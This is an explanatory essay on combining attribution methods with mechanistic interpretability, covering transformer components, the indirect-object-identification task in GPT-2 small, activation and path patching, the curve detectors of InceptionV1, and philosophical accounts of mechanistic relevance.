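# Combining mechanistic interpretability with attribution methods to find the components that matter in a neural network

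## Components, attribution and mechanisms

Attribution methods and mechanistic interpretability are two ways to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. People choose the procedure that sets the network's thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, but they do not choose the resulting numbers and mostly do not understand them. An attribution method scores each part of the network, or each part of its input, by its contribution to an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what the parts do and how they interact. Researchers often combine the two by using scores to narrow a very large network down to a few candidate parts, then studying those candidates more closely, which may or may not show what they do.

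### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a non-linear function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones, without anyone assigning a role to any particular neuron.

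Most language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Researchers often study GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI with about 117 million weights, tiny by current standards. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers called its embedding. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) notes that this list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small. The list stays that length through all twelve layers.

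Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, where it stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. One is the attention head, which moves information between tokens. For each token, the head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Different parameters determine which positions the head attends to and what information it moves, so researchers can examine the two separately. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each layer, 144 in all.

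An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one token at a time. It maps the token's list of numbers to a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has entries, applies the non-linear function, then maps the result back to the original length and adds it to the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which heads move and combine information across tokens, while MLP blocks often transform it or retrieve facts.

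Since every component adds to the stream and none overwrites it, the stream after the last layer is a plain sum:

$$h_{\text{end}} = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is what the heads of layer $\ell$ add between them, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is what the MLP block of that layer adds. A last set of weights converts $h_{\text{end}}$ into one score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that, for a fixed input, behaves roughly like multiplication by a constant.)

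The sum has a separate term for each component, but it does not show how a late head's output depends on what earlier components added to the residual stream.

### From heatmaps to component scores

The most familiar kind of attribution is a heatmap laid over a photograph. Suppose an image classifier labels a photo "dog". A researcher covers one small patch with a grey square, runs the classifier again and records how far the score for "dog" falls, then repeats this for every other patch. Colouring each patch by its drop gives the heatmap, also known as a saliency map. Using gradients takes less compute. They measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel, and one or a few passes through the network give all the scores.

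Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that three research communities have been doing versions of this same thing under different names:

- **Attribution to inputs** scores pixels, words or other pieces of what the model receives.
- **Attribution to training data** scores the examples the model learned from. In the simplest version a researcher deletes one example, retrains the model and records how its output changes.
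- **Attribution to components** scores the model's internal parts. The researcher disturbs one head or neuron, leaves the rest alone and again records the change.

Feature, data and component attribution all use a function that assigns scores for one output of the model, but they score input features, training examples and model components respectively. All three communities use perturbations, gradients, or a simple linear model fitted to the complicated one. Testing an input patch or an attention head by perturbation takes one more run of the model, while testing a training example this way requires retraining the model.

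The three kinds of score can also disagree in informative ways. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prediction whose input scores show no reliance on a sensitive attribute, while component scores identify neurons that encode a biased pattern. Training-data scores help explain where a behaviour came from but leave out the internal computation, so Barez and colleagues do not count them as a tool of mechanistic analysis. Even so, researchers increasingly use mechanistic analysis to suggest where a behaviour came from and then training-data attribution to check the suggestion.

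A component is any part of a trained network that a researcher can single out and score, such as a neuron, an attention head, an MLP block or a piece of the weights. It may also be a learned feature, which is a direction in the activations identified by a second model. Learned features are different from input features such as pixels.

The unified view is right that input and component attribution use the same arithmetic, but it omits a difference in how people can use the results. A viewer who sees a heatmap highlight a dog's muzzle already knows what a muzzle is, but when a component method highlights head 6 of layer 9, nobody knows in advance what that head does.

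### Indirect object identification

Indirect object identification (IOI) has become a common task for testing component scores. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on this task, using sentences about two people, one of whom hands something to the other. A typical example, from *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The sentence should end with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave".

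A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Experiments are needed to find out whether GPT-2 small does anything similar.

The task is attractive mostly for practical reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which examines the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong, lists several: the right answer is a single token, the template lets an experimenter vary names, places and objects in a controlled way, and there are earlier findings to compare with. But both the task and the model are small. Mueller and colleagues caution that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models, so success here is only weak evidence that a method will work on those models.

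**The contrast input.** While GPT-2 small processes the sentence about the apple, its activations carry a good deal besides the identity of the recipient. The text is English, it concerns a shop, someone is giving something, and a name is likely to follow. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that knocking out a component will have an effect if the component matters for any of these things. A second, closely matched sentence lets the researcher pick one of them and hold the others fixed. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, build the second sentence for IOI by changing one name:

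- Original input: "When Mary and John went to the store, **John** gave an apple to" (right answer: Mary)
- Contrast input: "When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave an apple to" (right answer: John)

Researchers often call these the clean and the corrupted input, although the second sentence has no errors. The two have the same length, the same pair of names and the same grammar, so any difference between the model's activations on them must come from the one changed word. A researcher can then copy a single component's activation from one run into the other and see whether the answer changes. This procedure is called activation patching.

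Other contrasts isolate other things. The table lists several for the sentence about the apple, adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda and from Mueller and colleagues.

| Names, in order of appearance | Right answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John (original) | Mary | |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | Who the recipient is, and where the recipient's name stands |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | Who the recipient is; the recipient's name still comes first |
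| John, Mary, John | Mary | Only where the recipient's name stands |
| Mary, John, Bob | None | Whether any name is repeated |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | All the names, and whether any is repeated |

The choice of contrast input can change which components score high. A component that registered only that some name had occurred twice would do the same thing in the first two rows, so it would score zero when the contrast is "Mary, John, Mary". It might well score high against "Mary, John, Bob". Mueller and colleagues say that the contrast input largely defines the task, and published scores for "the IOI task" are hard to compare unless they use the same contrast. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in the last row, while the circuit tests in *MIB* use the row with Bob.

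**The logit difference.** Researchers also need a number for how strongly the model favours the right answer. The usual one is

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

The logit difference is positive when the model rates "Mary" as more probable than "John". Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The contrast input is an IOI sentence with the roles exchanged, so the same subtraction should give about −3.56. Changing one word therefore changes the logit difference by roughly seven, and component scores are meant to identify which parts of the model are responsible for that change.

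Subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels the effect of any component that raises both equally, so the logit difference measures only what separates Mary from John. Zhang and Nanda recommend it over the probability of the right answer partly because probability can miss components that make that answer less likely.

The logit difference also ignores every word except the two names, so it can be good even when the model's top choice is some other word. In the tests by Mueller and colleagues, Llama-3.1 8B, a much larger model from Meta, almost always ranked the right name above the wrong one, but the right name was its top choice among all words only 71% of the time. For GPT-2 small, the figure was 92% on the same test and 79.7% in the run that *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports.

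### What a score leaves out

A method can give two heads the same high score on IOI even though they may be doing entirely different jobs. In Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small, some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Disturbing either group can reduce the logit difference. To tell them apart, the researchers had to look at which tokens each head attended to and design experiments around its suspected function.

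That further work is called mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as studying a network's inner computations in order to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. They cite a comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, where the researcher has all the machine code but not the programmer's intentions. The researcher hopes to recover a mechanism, which is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a behaviour. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe a cycle in which researchers break the network into components, propose a function for each, test the proposals against the model's behaviour, and start again where a test fails.

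Each turn of this cycle is slow. Barez and colleagues note that it takes researcher time and complex experiments as well as computing power. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and, with four neurons in each layer for every entry in the stream, nearly 37,000 MLP neurons. Wang and colleagues assigned roles to 26 heads, in what they believed was the largest effort of its kind at the time. They left the inner workings of the MLP blocks for later, although the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP block after the first layer. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, has 96 layers, which makes it impractical to study each part by hand.

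Mechanistic researchers need a way to decide where to look, and scores provide one. Mueller and colleagues describe the common practice of scoring every component and keeping those above a threshold. This is sensible, but it relies heavily on the scores. If a component with a real function falls below the threshold, researchers will probably never examine it in their later, more careful work.

Setting a threshold also requires some idea of what the score should measure. Suppose a component makes GPT-2 small produce *some* name after "gave an apple to". Without it, the model might never produce "Mary". Yet the component scores zero against the contrast input above, because a name fits both sentences. It can be left out when explaining why the model chose "Mary" over "John", but not when explaining how the model completes the sentence.

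In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) treats choosing the parts as the first step of any explanation. He describes this step as a search for epistemically relevant elements, which are robust patterns that underlie the system's behaviour and bear on what a particular person wants to know about it. Much of the experimental literature uses criteria that do not refer to what a person wants to know. By one criterion, a component is relevant if changing it changes the output. By another, it is relevant if it accounts for a large share of the output. A stricter criterion requires it to serve a specific function in the mechanism. These criteria can select different components from the same network on the same sentence, and researchers disagree about which of them, if any, determines whether a component is relevant to an explanation.

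## Relevance as a role in a mechanism

Several philosophers of science have taken a view of explanation from biology and applied it to AI. On this view, a component is relevant when it both plays a role in the mechanism that produces a behaviour and knowing that role helps answer someone's question. A high attribution score may be a good reason to examine a component, but it does not establish that the component meets either condition.

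### Opacity and the person asking

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) takes its notion of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A system is opaque to a person who does not know its epistemically relevant elements (EREs). As in Rabiza's account, which elements are relevant depends on what that person wants to know. The term is deliberately broad, so an ERE might be a neuron, a group of neurons spread over several layers, or a pattern of wiring that recurs throughout the network. Any information that uncovers EREs can serve as an explanation.

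A network can therefore be opaque to one person and not to another. A researcher who wants to know why GPT-2 small favours "Mary" over "John" has to find the heads that detect the repeated name. Someone who wants to know how the model keeps its verbs in the right tense probably needs to find other parts, and doesn't need to know about those heads. A network also becomes less opaque to a person as they learn more, and Kästner and Crook add that fewer elements may count as relevant when little is at stake.

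They also use the term "functionally relevant component" for any unit or structure that serves a specific function within the system. In their account of mechanistic explanation, these components and EREs largely coincide, but the distinction is useful because a head can serve a function that has no bearing on anyone's question, and some EREs are not components. For example, the image classifier InceptionV1 has many groups of neurons that detect the same shape at different angles. This repetition helps people understand the network, although no single part is responsible for it.

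This makes relevance only partly a matter of taste. A person's question fixes which behaviour needs explaining and in how much detail, but experiments determine whether a particular head copies a name to the output. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* applies the same idea to the depth of an explanation. Mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and an explanation stops at parts that the people concerned regard as unproblematic.

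*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) goes further and rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one. The paper proposes judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. These aims can favor different decompositions, since the parts that are most convenient for steering a model may not be the ones that best explain it. If this view is right, describing a network's components as relevant is incomplete without specifying what they are relevant to.

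### Single tools and coordinated research

Most research on explainable AI (XAI) follows what Kästner and Crook call a divide-and-conquer strategy. Researchers develop many explanation methods, identify the situations in which people need explanations, and match methods to situations. One well-known method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour and shows which input features mattered for a given decision. Other methods identify what would have had to be different about a person's case for the decision to change.

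Kästner and Crook accept that such methods work for their purposes. LIME, for example, has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better. But they object that none of these methods shows how the trained network gets from input to output, so the methods are a poor guide to its behaviour in new situations. They compare the methods to measuring instruments such as an EEG, which records electrical potentials in the brain but cannot reveal the brain's structure. Using more instruments does not solve the problem if the readings remain unconnected.

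They want a "holistic" explanation, meaning an account of how a network's parts work together. This differs from what the XAI literature calls a global method, which describes a whole model instead of a single decision. A plot of the average effect of one input feature on the output is global, but it doesn't show how the network is organised internally.

Kästner and Crook's remedy is to study networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers look for patterns, propose functions for them, intervene, and revise their hypotheses using several kinds of evidence. Kästner and Crook say explicitly that this approach differs from ordinary XAI in how it coordinates the work, not in its methods, so researchers can still use heatmaps and LIME explanations alongside other tools. This makes the contrast with ordinary XAI less sharp than their label for it suggests.

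Rabiza gives attribution a more definite role in finding EREs. In image recognition, heatmaps, feature visualisation and relevance propagation (which passes an output score backward through the layers) can point to structures larger than single neurons. These structures are potential EREs if they represent features of the input, which researchers can often check by intervening. Rabiza concludes that mechanistic analysis, combined with tools suited to the application, yields EREs by identifying functionally relevant components and clarifying their roles.

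Using fast tools to pick out candidate components and slower experiments to examine them is a sensible division of labour. Rabiza supports it with case studies in which the researchers succeeded. These show that the combination can work, but they cannot show how often the tools select the wrong components or miss the right ones.

### Taking a network apart

Philosophers of biology distinguish three activities in the search for a mechanism, and both Rabiza and Kästner and Crook apply them to networks.

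- **Decomposition** breaks a behaviour down into sub-functions, or a system into parts. For the IOI task, the sub-functions might be to notice the repeated name, rule it out and output the other one.
- **Localisation** assigns a sub-function to a particular part of the system, which researchers then have to show performs it.
- **Recomposition** puts the proposed parts back together in a working model, whose behaviour researchers can compare with the original's. Rabiza treats this step as optional.

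Researchers can decompose the IOI task without examining the network, so the result may match how a person would do the task more closely than how GPT-2 small does it. Localisation is riskier because it requires finding something inside the network that performs each sub-function. If the search fails, the proposed sub-functions may be wrong, and researchers return to decomposition.

The search can also fail because features do not always correspond one-to-one with neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons like this, with several unrelated meanings, are called polysemantic. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, their connection has 25 possible interpretations, which nobody can consider separately. The paper also describes a car-detecting neuron whose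 information the next layer spreads over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

Kästner and Crook reply that the parts can be distributed patterns and need not line up with neurons or layers. They add that decomposability comes in degrees, and that only serious attempts will show how decomposable a given network is. Rabiza is more cautious because in some systems every part's behaviour depends heavily on many others, and decomposition may then produce explanations that hold only for a small subsystem or a toy model. For such cases, Rabiza suggests explanations that appeal to the overall pattern of connections instead of assigning a function to each part.

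Kästner and Crook's reply is fair, but it makes their position depend on which networks researchers have tried to take apart. They have a stronger answer to the objection that biologists do not fully understand brains either, after decades of effort. Researchers know every weight in a network, can run almost any experiment they like on it, and can even design networks to be easier to study.

A more philosophical objection is that neural networks are too abstract to count as mechanisms. Rabiza takes a strict standard from the philosopher Carl Craver, under which a mechanistic explanation must cover all the causally relevant parts without gaps. But a network is normally a mathematical specification that a computer carries out as a series of matrix operations, and no physical object in the machine corresponds to an individual neuron.

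Rabiza answers that the analysis of a network is a "mechanism sketch", a term from earlier work by Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver. A sketch describes what the parts do and how they fit together, but deliberately omits some structural detail. It still constrains the hardware, since a physical system can run the network only if it has enough distinct states that change in the right ways. Rabiza compares this to a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose tape and processing head explain what it computes even if nobody builds one.

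The reply seems good enough for finding relevant components. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small can run on the same chip, so facts about the chip will rarely explain why one head matters and another does not. Hardware becomes relevant for other questions, such as why a large model performs badly on a phone.

### Components and background conditions

Suppose researchers have found a head that might belong to the IOI mechanism. They need some test of whether it does. Craver proposed one for neuroscience in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), under the name of mutual manipulability. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* gives a compact version. Let $S$ be the whole system and $\psi$ its behaviour, and let $X$ be the part and $\varphi$ what the part does. Then $X$'s $\varphi$-ing is a component of $S$'s $\psi$-ing if

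1. $X$ is a part of $S$,
2. an ideal intervention on $X$'s $\varphi$-ing would change $S$'s $\psi$-ing, and
3. an ideal intervention on $S$'s $\psi$-ing would change $X$'s $\varphi$-ing.

For the head to pass this test, disturbing it must change how GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences, and getting the model to complete such a sentence must change what the head does. Requiring both is stricter than requiring only that the head affects the output. For example, later layers might rely on a neuron whose activation is always the same. Setting that neuron to zero might wreck the model's answers, but it would fail the test because it does the same thing on an IOI sentence as on a shopping list.

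Craver took his notion of an "ideal" intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation, in which an intervention must change one variable without also changing others that could affect the outcome. In 2016 Baumgartner and Gebharter objected that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way. When GPT-2 small completes a sentence, that behaviour consists of what its parts do, so anything that changes the behaviour must also change some of the parts directly. A change in the head is therefore no evidence that the whole acted on it. Krickel defends Craver's approach in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, but first states the objection more simply: the approach uses a theory of causation to define a relation that is supposed not to be causal.

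The critics also proposed an alternative that treats the impossibility itself as evidence. As *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments* (Şerban and Holm) describes it, researchers find that they cannot change the whole without changing its parts, and the best explanation is that the parts constitute the whole. This avoids the impossible experiment, but it works only if there is no way at all to change the whole separately from its parts, and a finite series of failed attempts can only make that probable.

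Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, reply that the critics conflate what constitutive relevance means, how researchers detect it, and what kind of relation it is. They keep a revised version of the test, called "matched interlevel experiments", as a way to detect relevance. They take the relation itself to be causal betweenness, meaning that a component lies on a causal path from the conditions that start a behaviour to its result.

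This makes the puzzle about wholes much less pressing for neural networks. A researcher changes the prompt and observes the head, then changes the head and observes the logit difference. Neither experiment requires intervening on "the whole" separately from its input and its parts. Both are routine in interpretability research, although running only the second gives half of the evidence.

The dispute continues, partly because a theory of mechanisms must also separate a mechanism's constituents from everything else. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) point out in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that Craver's original theory was meant to do this too. By Craver's own standard, a good explanation describes "all and only" the relevant components and their organisation. It therefore leaves out background conditions, which a behaviour depends on but which are not part of the mechanism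 that produces it.

Background conditions can be hard to exclude from a mechanism. A person whose heart stops can't read, and an exciting page may make the heart beat faster. The heart and reading therefore affect each other, and the heart lies on a causal path from the page to the reader's next thought, but hardly anyone would include it in an explanation of how people read.

A component can be necessary for a task without being part of the mechanism that performs it. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small cannot do the IOI task without its later MLP blocks. The activations of these blocks also vary with the sentence. The blocks may help choose the name, or they may only keep the model in a state where it can process English. Researchers cannot determine which, even if they both change the activations to see the effect on the output and change the sentence to see the effect on the activations.

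A contrast input helps here because any component that behaves the same way on both sentences is excluded as background. But a component excluded under one contrast, like the repeated-name detector in the earlier example, may matter a great deal under another.

Whether a part of the network counts as a component or as background therefore depends on the contrast, and choosing a contrast is a way of asking a question. This fits Kästner and Crook's view that relevance depends on what someone wants to know, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a single list of all and only the components of a network's mechanism.

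### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The case for this view of relevance relies heavily on one investigation, which is Kästner and Crook's only detailed example and one of two main examples in Rabiza's chapter. A team at OpenAI published it in 2020 and 2021 as a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*. The team studied InceptionV1, a network from 2014 that sorts photographs into categories, many of them breeds of dog. Nothing in its training refers to curves. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron's weights cover a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same weights at every position.

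In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) focused on neuron 379 of a layer called 3b. They began with feature visualisation, in which a computer creates an image and adjusts it to make one neuron fire as strongly as possible. Each time, the result was a curve at a particular angle, even when they added a term that rewarded variety. Everything in such an image is there because it increased the neuron's activation, so the method gives causal evidence that curves excite the neuron. But these images are extreme and look nothing like photographs, and the neuron could also respond, more weakly, to something else.

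Studying one neuron at a time also hides how neurons are related. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the 1,056 neurons of the network's first five layers into families, such as lines, curves and colour contrasts. They found ten curve detectors in layer 3b, each tuned to a different angle. The sorting suggested what to investigate next but proved little by itself. The researchers call the families ad hoc, suspect that some are real and others merely convenient, and spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons.

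Sorting neurons requires names for what they do, and critics expect this to be difficult because a network may rely on features for which people have no concept. One encouraging example is a family of neurons in the same layers that initially puzzled the researchers. They eventually realised that these neurons respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, which is a useful cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. The feature had no name, so the researchers coined the term "high-low frequency detectors".

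Kästner and Crook regard forming new concepts as an ordinary part of science, and it worked in this case. But Rabiza doubts that people will be able to grasp everything networks use, and even interpreting InceptionV1 takes some judgement. In the layer after 3b, one apparent curve detector turned out to respond to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The person describing it partly decides whether it counts as detecting a shape or a kind of object.

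On real photographs, neuron 379 fired in only 11% of cases. Curves at the expected angle activated it most strongly, and flattened or tilted curves activated it less. Curves more than 45 degrees off inhibited it most. Many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks, and looking at these photographs cannot establish whether the neuron detects clocks or their curved rims.

Attribution helped to decide between these two readings. Before its non-linear function is applied, the neuron's value is a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer:

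$$z = b + \sum_i w_i a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of an earlier neuron at some position, $w_i$ is the weight on its connection to neuron 379, and $b$ is a constant. The attribution score of each earlier neuron is $w_i a_i$. Strictly, the layer computes this in two steps, and the researchers ignored a non-linearity between them. They used feature visualisation to turn the scores for each photograph into a picture of what had affected neuron 379. The pictures showed the curves in the photographs.

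Cammarata also classified more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve", and they corresponded well to different ranges of activation. Cammarata had noticed no curve in some of the images that excited the neuron, but their attribution pictures revealed faint ones. The researchers concluded that the neuron sometimes detects curves better than a person can. That may be true, but the attribution pictures are not fully independent evidence. They are built from earlier neurons, many of which respond to lines and curves, so they are likely to look curved.

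There was a more awkward result. Strong activations are so rare that most of the images labelled as curves had produced a weak response or none. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves. They argued that it was better to weight each activation by its size, since large activations affect later layers more. If $p(a)$ is how often the activation $a$ occurs, the neuron's average output is

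$$\mathbb{E}[a] = \int a\,p(a)\,da$$

and curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of it. They suggested that the remainder came from labelling errors and misfires. That is a large remainder to explain away, and photographs alone would have left room for doubt about what the neuron detects.

Drawn images let the researchers vary a curve's angle, radius, colour and filling one at a time, which no collection of photographs allows. Simple drawings of curves raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and filling made little difference, and Kästner and Crook point out that this counts against the idea that the neuron recognises a fixed set of curved objects. Sharp angles activated it less than rounded ones did. The researchers also rotated photographs that activated one curve detector, and as it stopped firing, its neighbour in the family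 began to fire.

The drawings also showed that the neuron is a rather fragile curve detector, since barely visible changes in angle or radius could alter its activation by several standard deviations. Even with more drawings, the researchers could learn only what the neuron responds to. They still didn't know how the network computes that response.

A five-by-five grid of weights connects an earlier curve detector to a later one, with one weight for each relative position. When both neurons are tuned to the same angle, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron fires when the earlier one detects pieces of curve all along the arc. Earlier detectors tuned to the opposite angle have negative weights to the later neuron and suppress it.

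Interpreting the grid requires knowing what both neurons respond to, so the earlier experiments had to come first. The researchers repeated the procedure layer by layer to follow the connections back to the input. The first layer has filters for simple edges. Later layers combine these into lines and small curves, and then into full curves. The whole circuit has about 50,000 parameters. Olah and colleagues add that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

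Finally, in *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tried to build the circuit themselves by setting the weights of a new network by hand, following the algorithm they believed they had found. When they showed drawn curves to both networks, the hand-set neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did over a range of angles and radii.

Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning one that a false hypothesis would very probably have failed. It is certainly harder to pass than a test of whether the explanation sounds plausible, because a misunderstanding at any stage could have left the artificial neurons responding to the wrong things. But alone it would show only that the proposed algorithm is enough to produce such responses, and a different algorithm might produce them too. The researchers had read the algorithm from InceptionV1's weights, which is the reason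 to think InceptionV1 uses it. The small weights they did not understand might still matter for images unlike the drawings.

Later work found that the list of curve detectors was incomplete, even though they are one of the most carefully studied families in any network. The ten original detectors leave gaps in the range of angles they cover, which *Curve Detectors* explained in part by other neurons that respond to curves at two angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which look for features spread over several neurons, and found additional curve detectors that fill earlier gaps. Researchers had missed these because they had searched mainly among single neurons.

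The case was also favourable. The researchers chose early layers, which are close to the input and have relatively few neurons, partly because they are easy to study. Curves are also easy to draw. Even so, work they had expected to take a week took months. The circuit has roughly 1% of InceptionV1's parameters, and GPT-3 has about 30,000 times as many parameters as the whole of InceptionV1. Kästner and Crook hope that recurring patterns and automation will reduce the labour, and that findings will transfer between networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several other image classifiers, including AlexNet and VGG19, but they call their evidence that the same features recur across networks anecdotal.

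The researchers explained how InceptionV1 detects curves, but the network's task is to classify photographs. They traced connections from the curve detectors to later neurons for circles and spirals, so the detectors probably contribute to some classifications. But none of the seven arguments that Olah and colleagues give for the detectors measures how much a label such as "dog" depends on them. Someone who wants to know why the network labelled a particular photograph "dog" would have to change the detectors' activations and see whether the label changes.

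## Relevance as the effect of an intervention

Most experiments on language models count a component as relevant if altering it alters the model's behaviour. This test requires no theory of mechanisms and no knowledge of what the component does, so a program can run it on every head in a model. The result depends, however, on what researchers put in the component's place and how the rest of the network responds.

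### Activation patching in two directions

To apply activation patching to one head of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, a researcher would:

1. run the model on the contrast input ("... Mary gave an apple to") and save the head's output,
2. run the model on the original input ("... John gave an apple to"), but overwrite the head's output with the saved one,
3. let the later layers compute as usual, and record the logit difference.

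The two unpatched runs have average logit differences of 3.56 and about −3.56, which provide a scale for the effect of a patch. If patching a head lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 2.14, the patch has moved the model a fifth of the way towards the wrong answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction "noising". It tests necessity, because everything before the patch has processed the original sentence. If the model still favours "Mary" as strongly as before, the information it lost was not necessary. "Denoising" copies the head's output from the original run into the contrast run. That run otherwise favours "John", so a return to "Mary" shows that the head's information is sufficient to restore the answer.

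Noising and denoising can identify different components. Suppose a later head works only when it receives signals from both head A and head B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it because the other signal is still wrong. If either signal is enough, noising A has no effect while B still works, but denoising A restores the behaviour. A researcher who patches in only one direction may therefore miss components that the other direction would find.

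Showing that a component is sufficient also doesn't show that it works alone, because patching a late component can restore the results of a chain of earlier ones without revealing any of them. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its saved activation already reflects the head's effect.

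Researchers now use both denoising and noising on much larger models. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied five open models as they solved logic puzzles step by step. When a model had to choose a premise or a rule, denoising about 3% of its heads together restored nearly all of the logit difference, and noising the same heads largely removed it. The heads that gathered facts from the prompt had much weaker effects, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to several heads carrying the same information.

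### What to put in a component's place

Ablation removes a component's contribution, and researchers have several ways of doing this.

| Replacement | What it removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component adds | Later components may depend on its usual output |
| Average over a set of sentences | Whatever varies among those sentences | No real sentence may produce the average |
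| Value on a contrast input | Whatever differs between the two inputs | The result applies to that contrast |

Wang and colleagues replaced a component's output with its average rather than with zero. They found that zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the component's average output.

Averaging over sentences preserves the information they share. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve that information, which is a large part of what the task requires. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also computed a separate average for each sentence template to preserve each head's grammatical information.

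Contrast inputs allow the most precise experiments. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, suggests zero ablation when no contrast pair is available.

### How researchers found the IOI circuit

Activation patching can show that a head matters without showing which later components depend on it, since the effects of a patch spread through all the layers that follow. An early head might affect the logits directly, or it might supply information to a later head that does.

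Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. They changed a head's output only along chosen paths, such as those leading to one later head, and kept the other heads along the way at their original values. If the logit difference fell, the connection mattered. The method therefore identifies connections as well as components, which together form a circuit.

The researchers started at the output and worked backward. Patching the paths from each head to the logits showed that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head) contributed strongly to the right answer. These heads attended mainly to "Mary". To check whether these heads copy names in general, they used the heads' weights to calculate what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average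 head.

The next question was why these "name movers" attend to "Mary" and not "John". Path patching into the part of each name mover that determines where it attends led to four heads in layers 7 and 8. Disrupting them made the name movers attend more to "John". Another round of patching found the heads that supply those four. In all, the circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Role in the sentence about the apple |
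|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record, at each word, which word came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", signal where the name occurred before |
| Induction heads | Provide a similar signal, using the output of previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (four) | Carry the signal to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers (three) | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
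| Negative name movers (two) | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers (eight) | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

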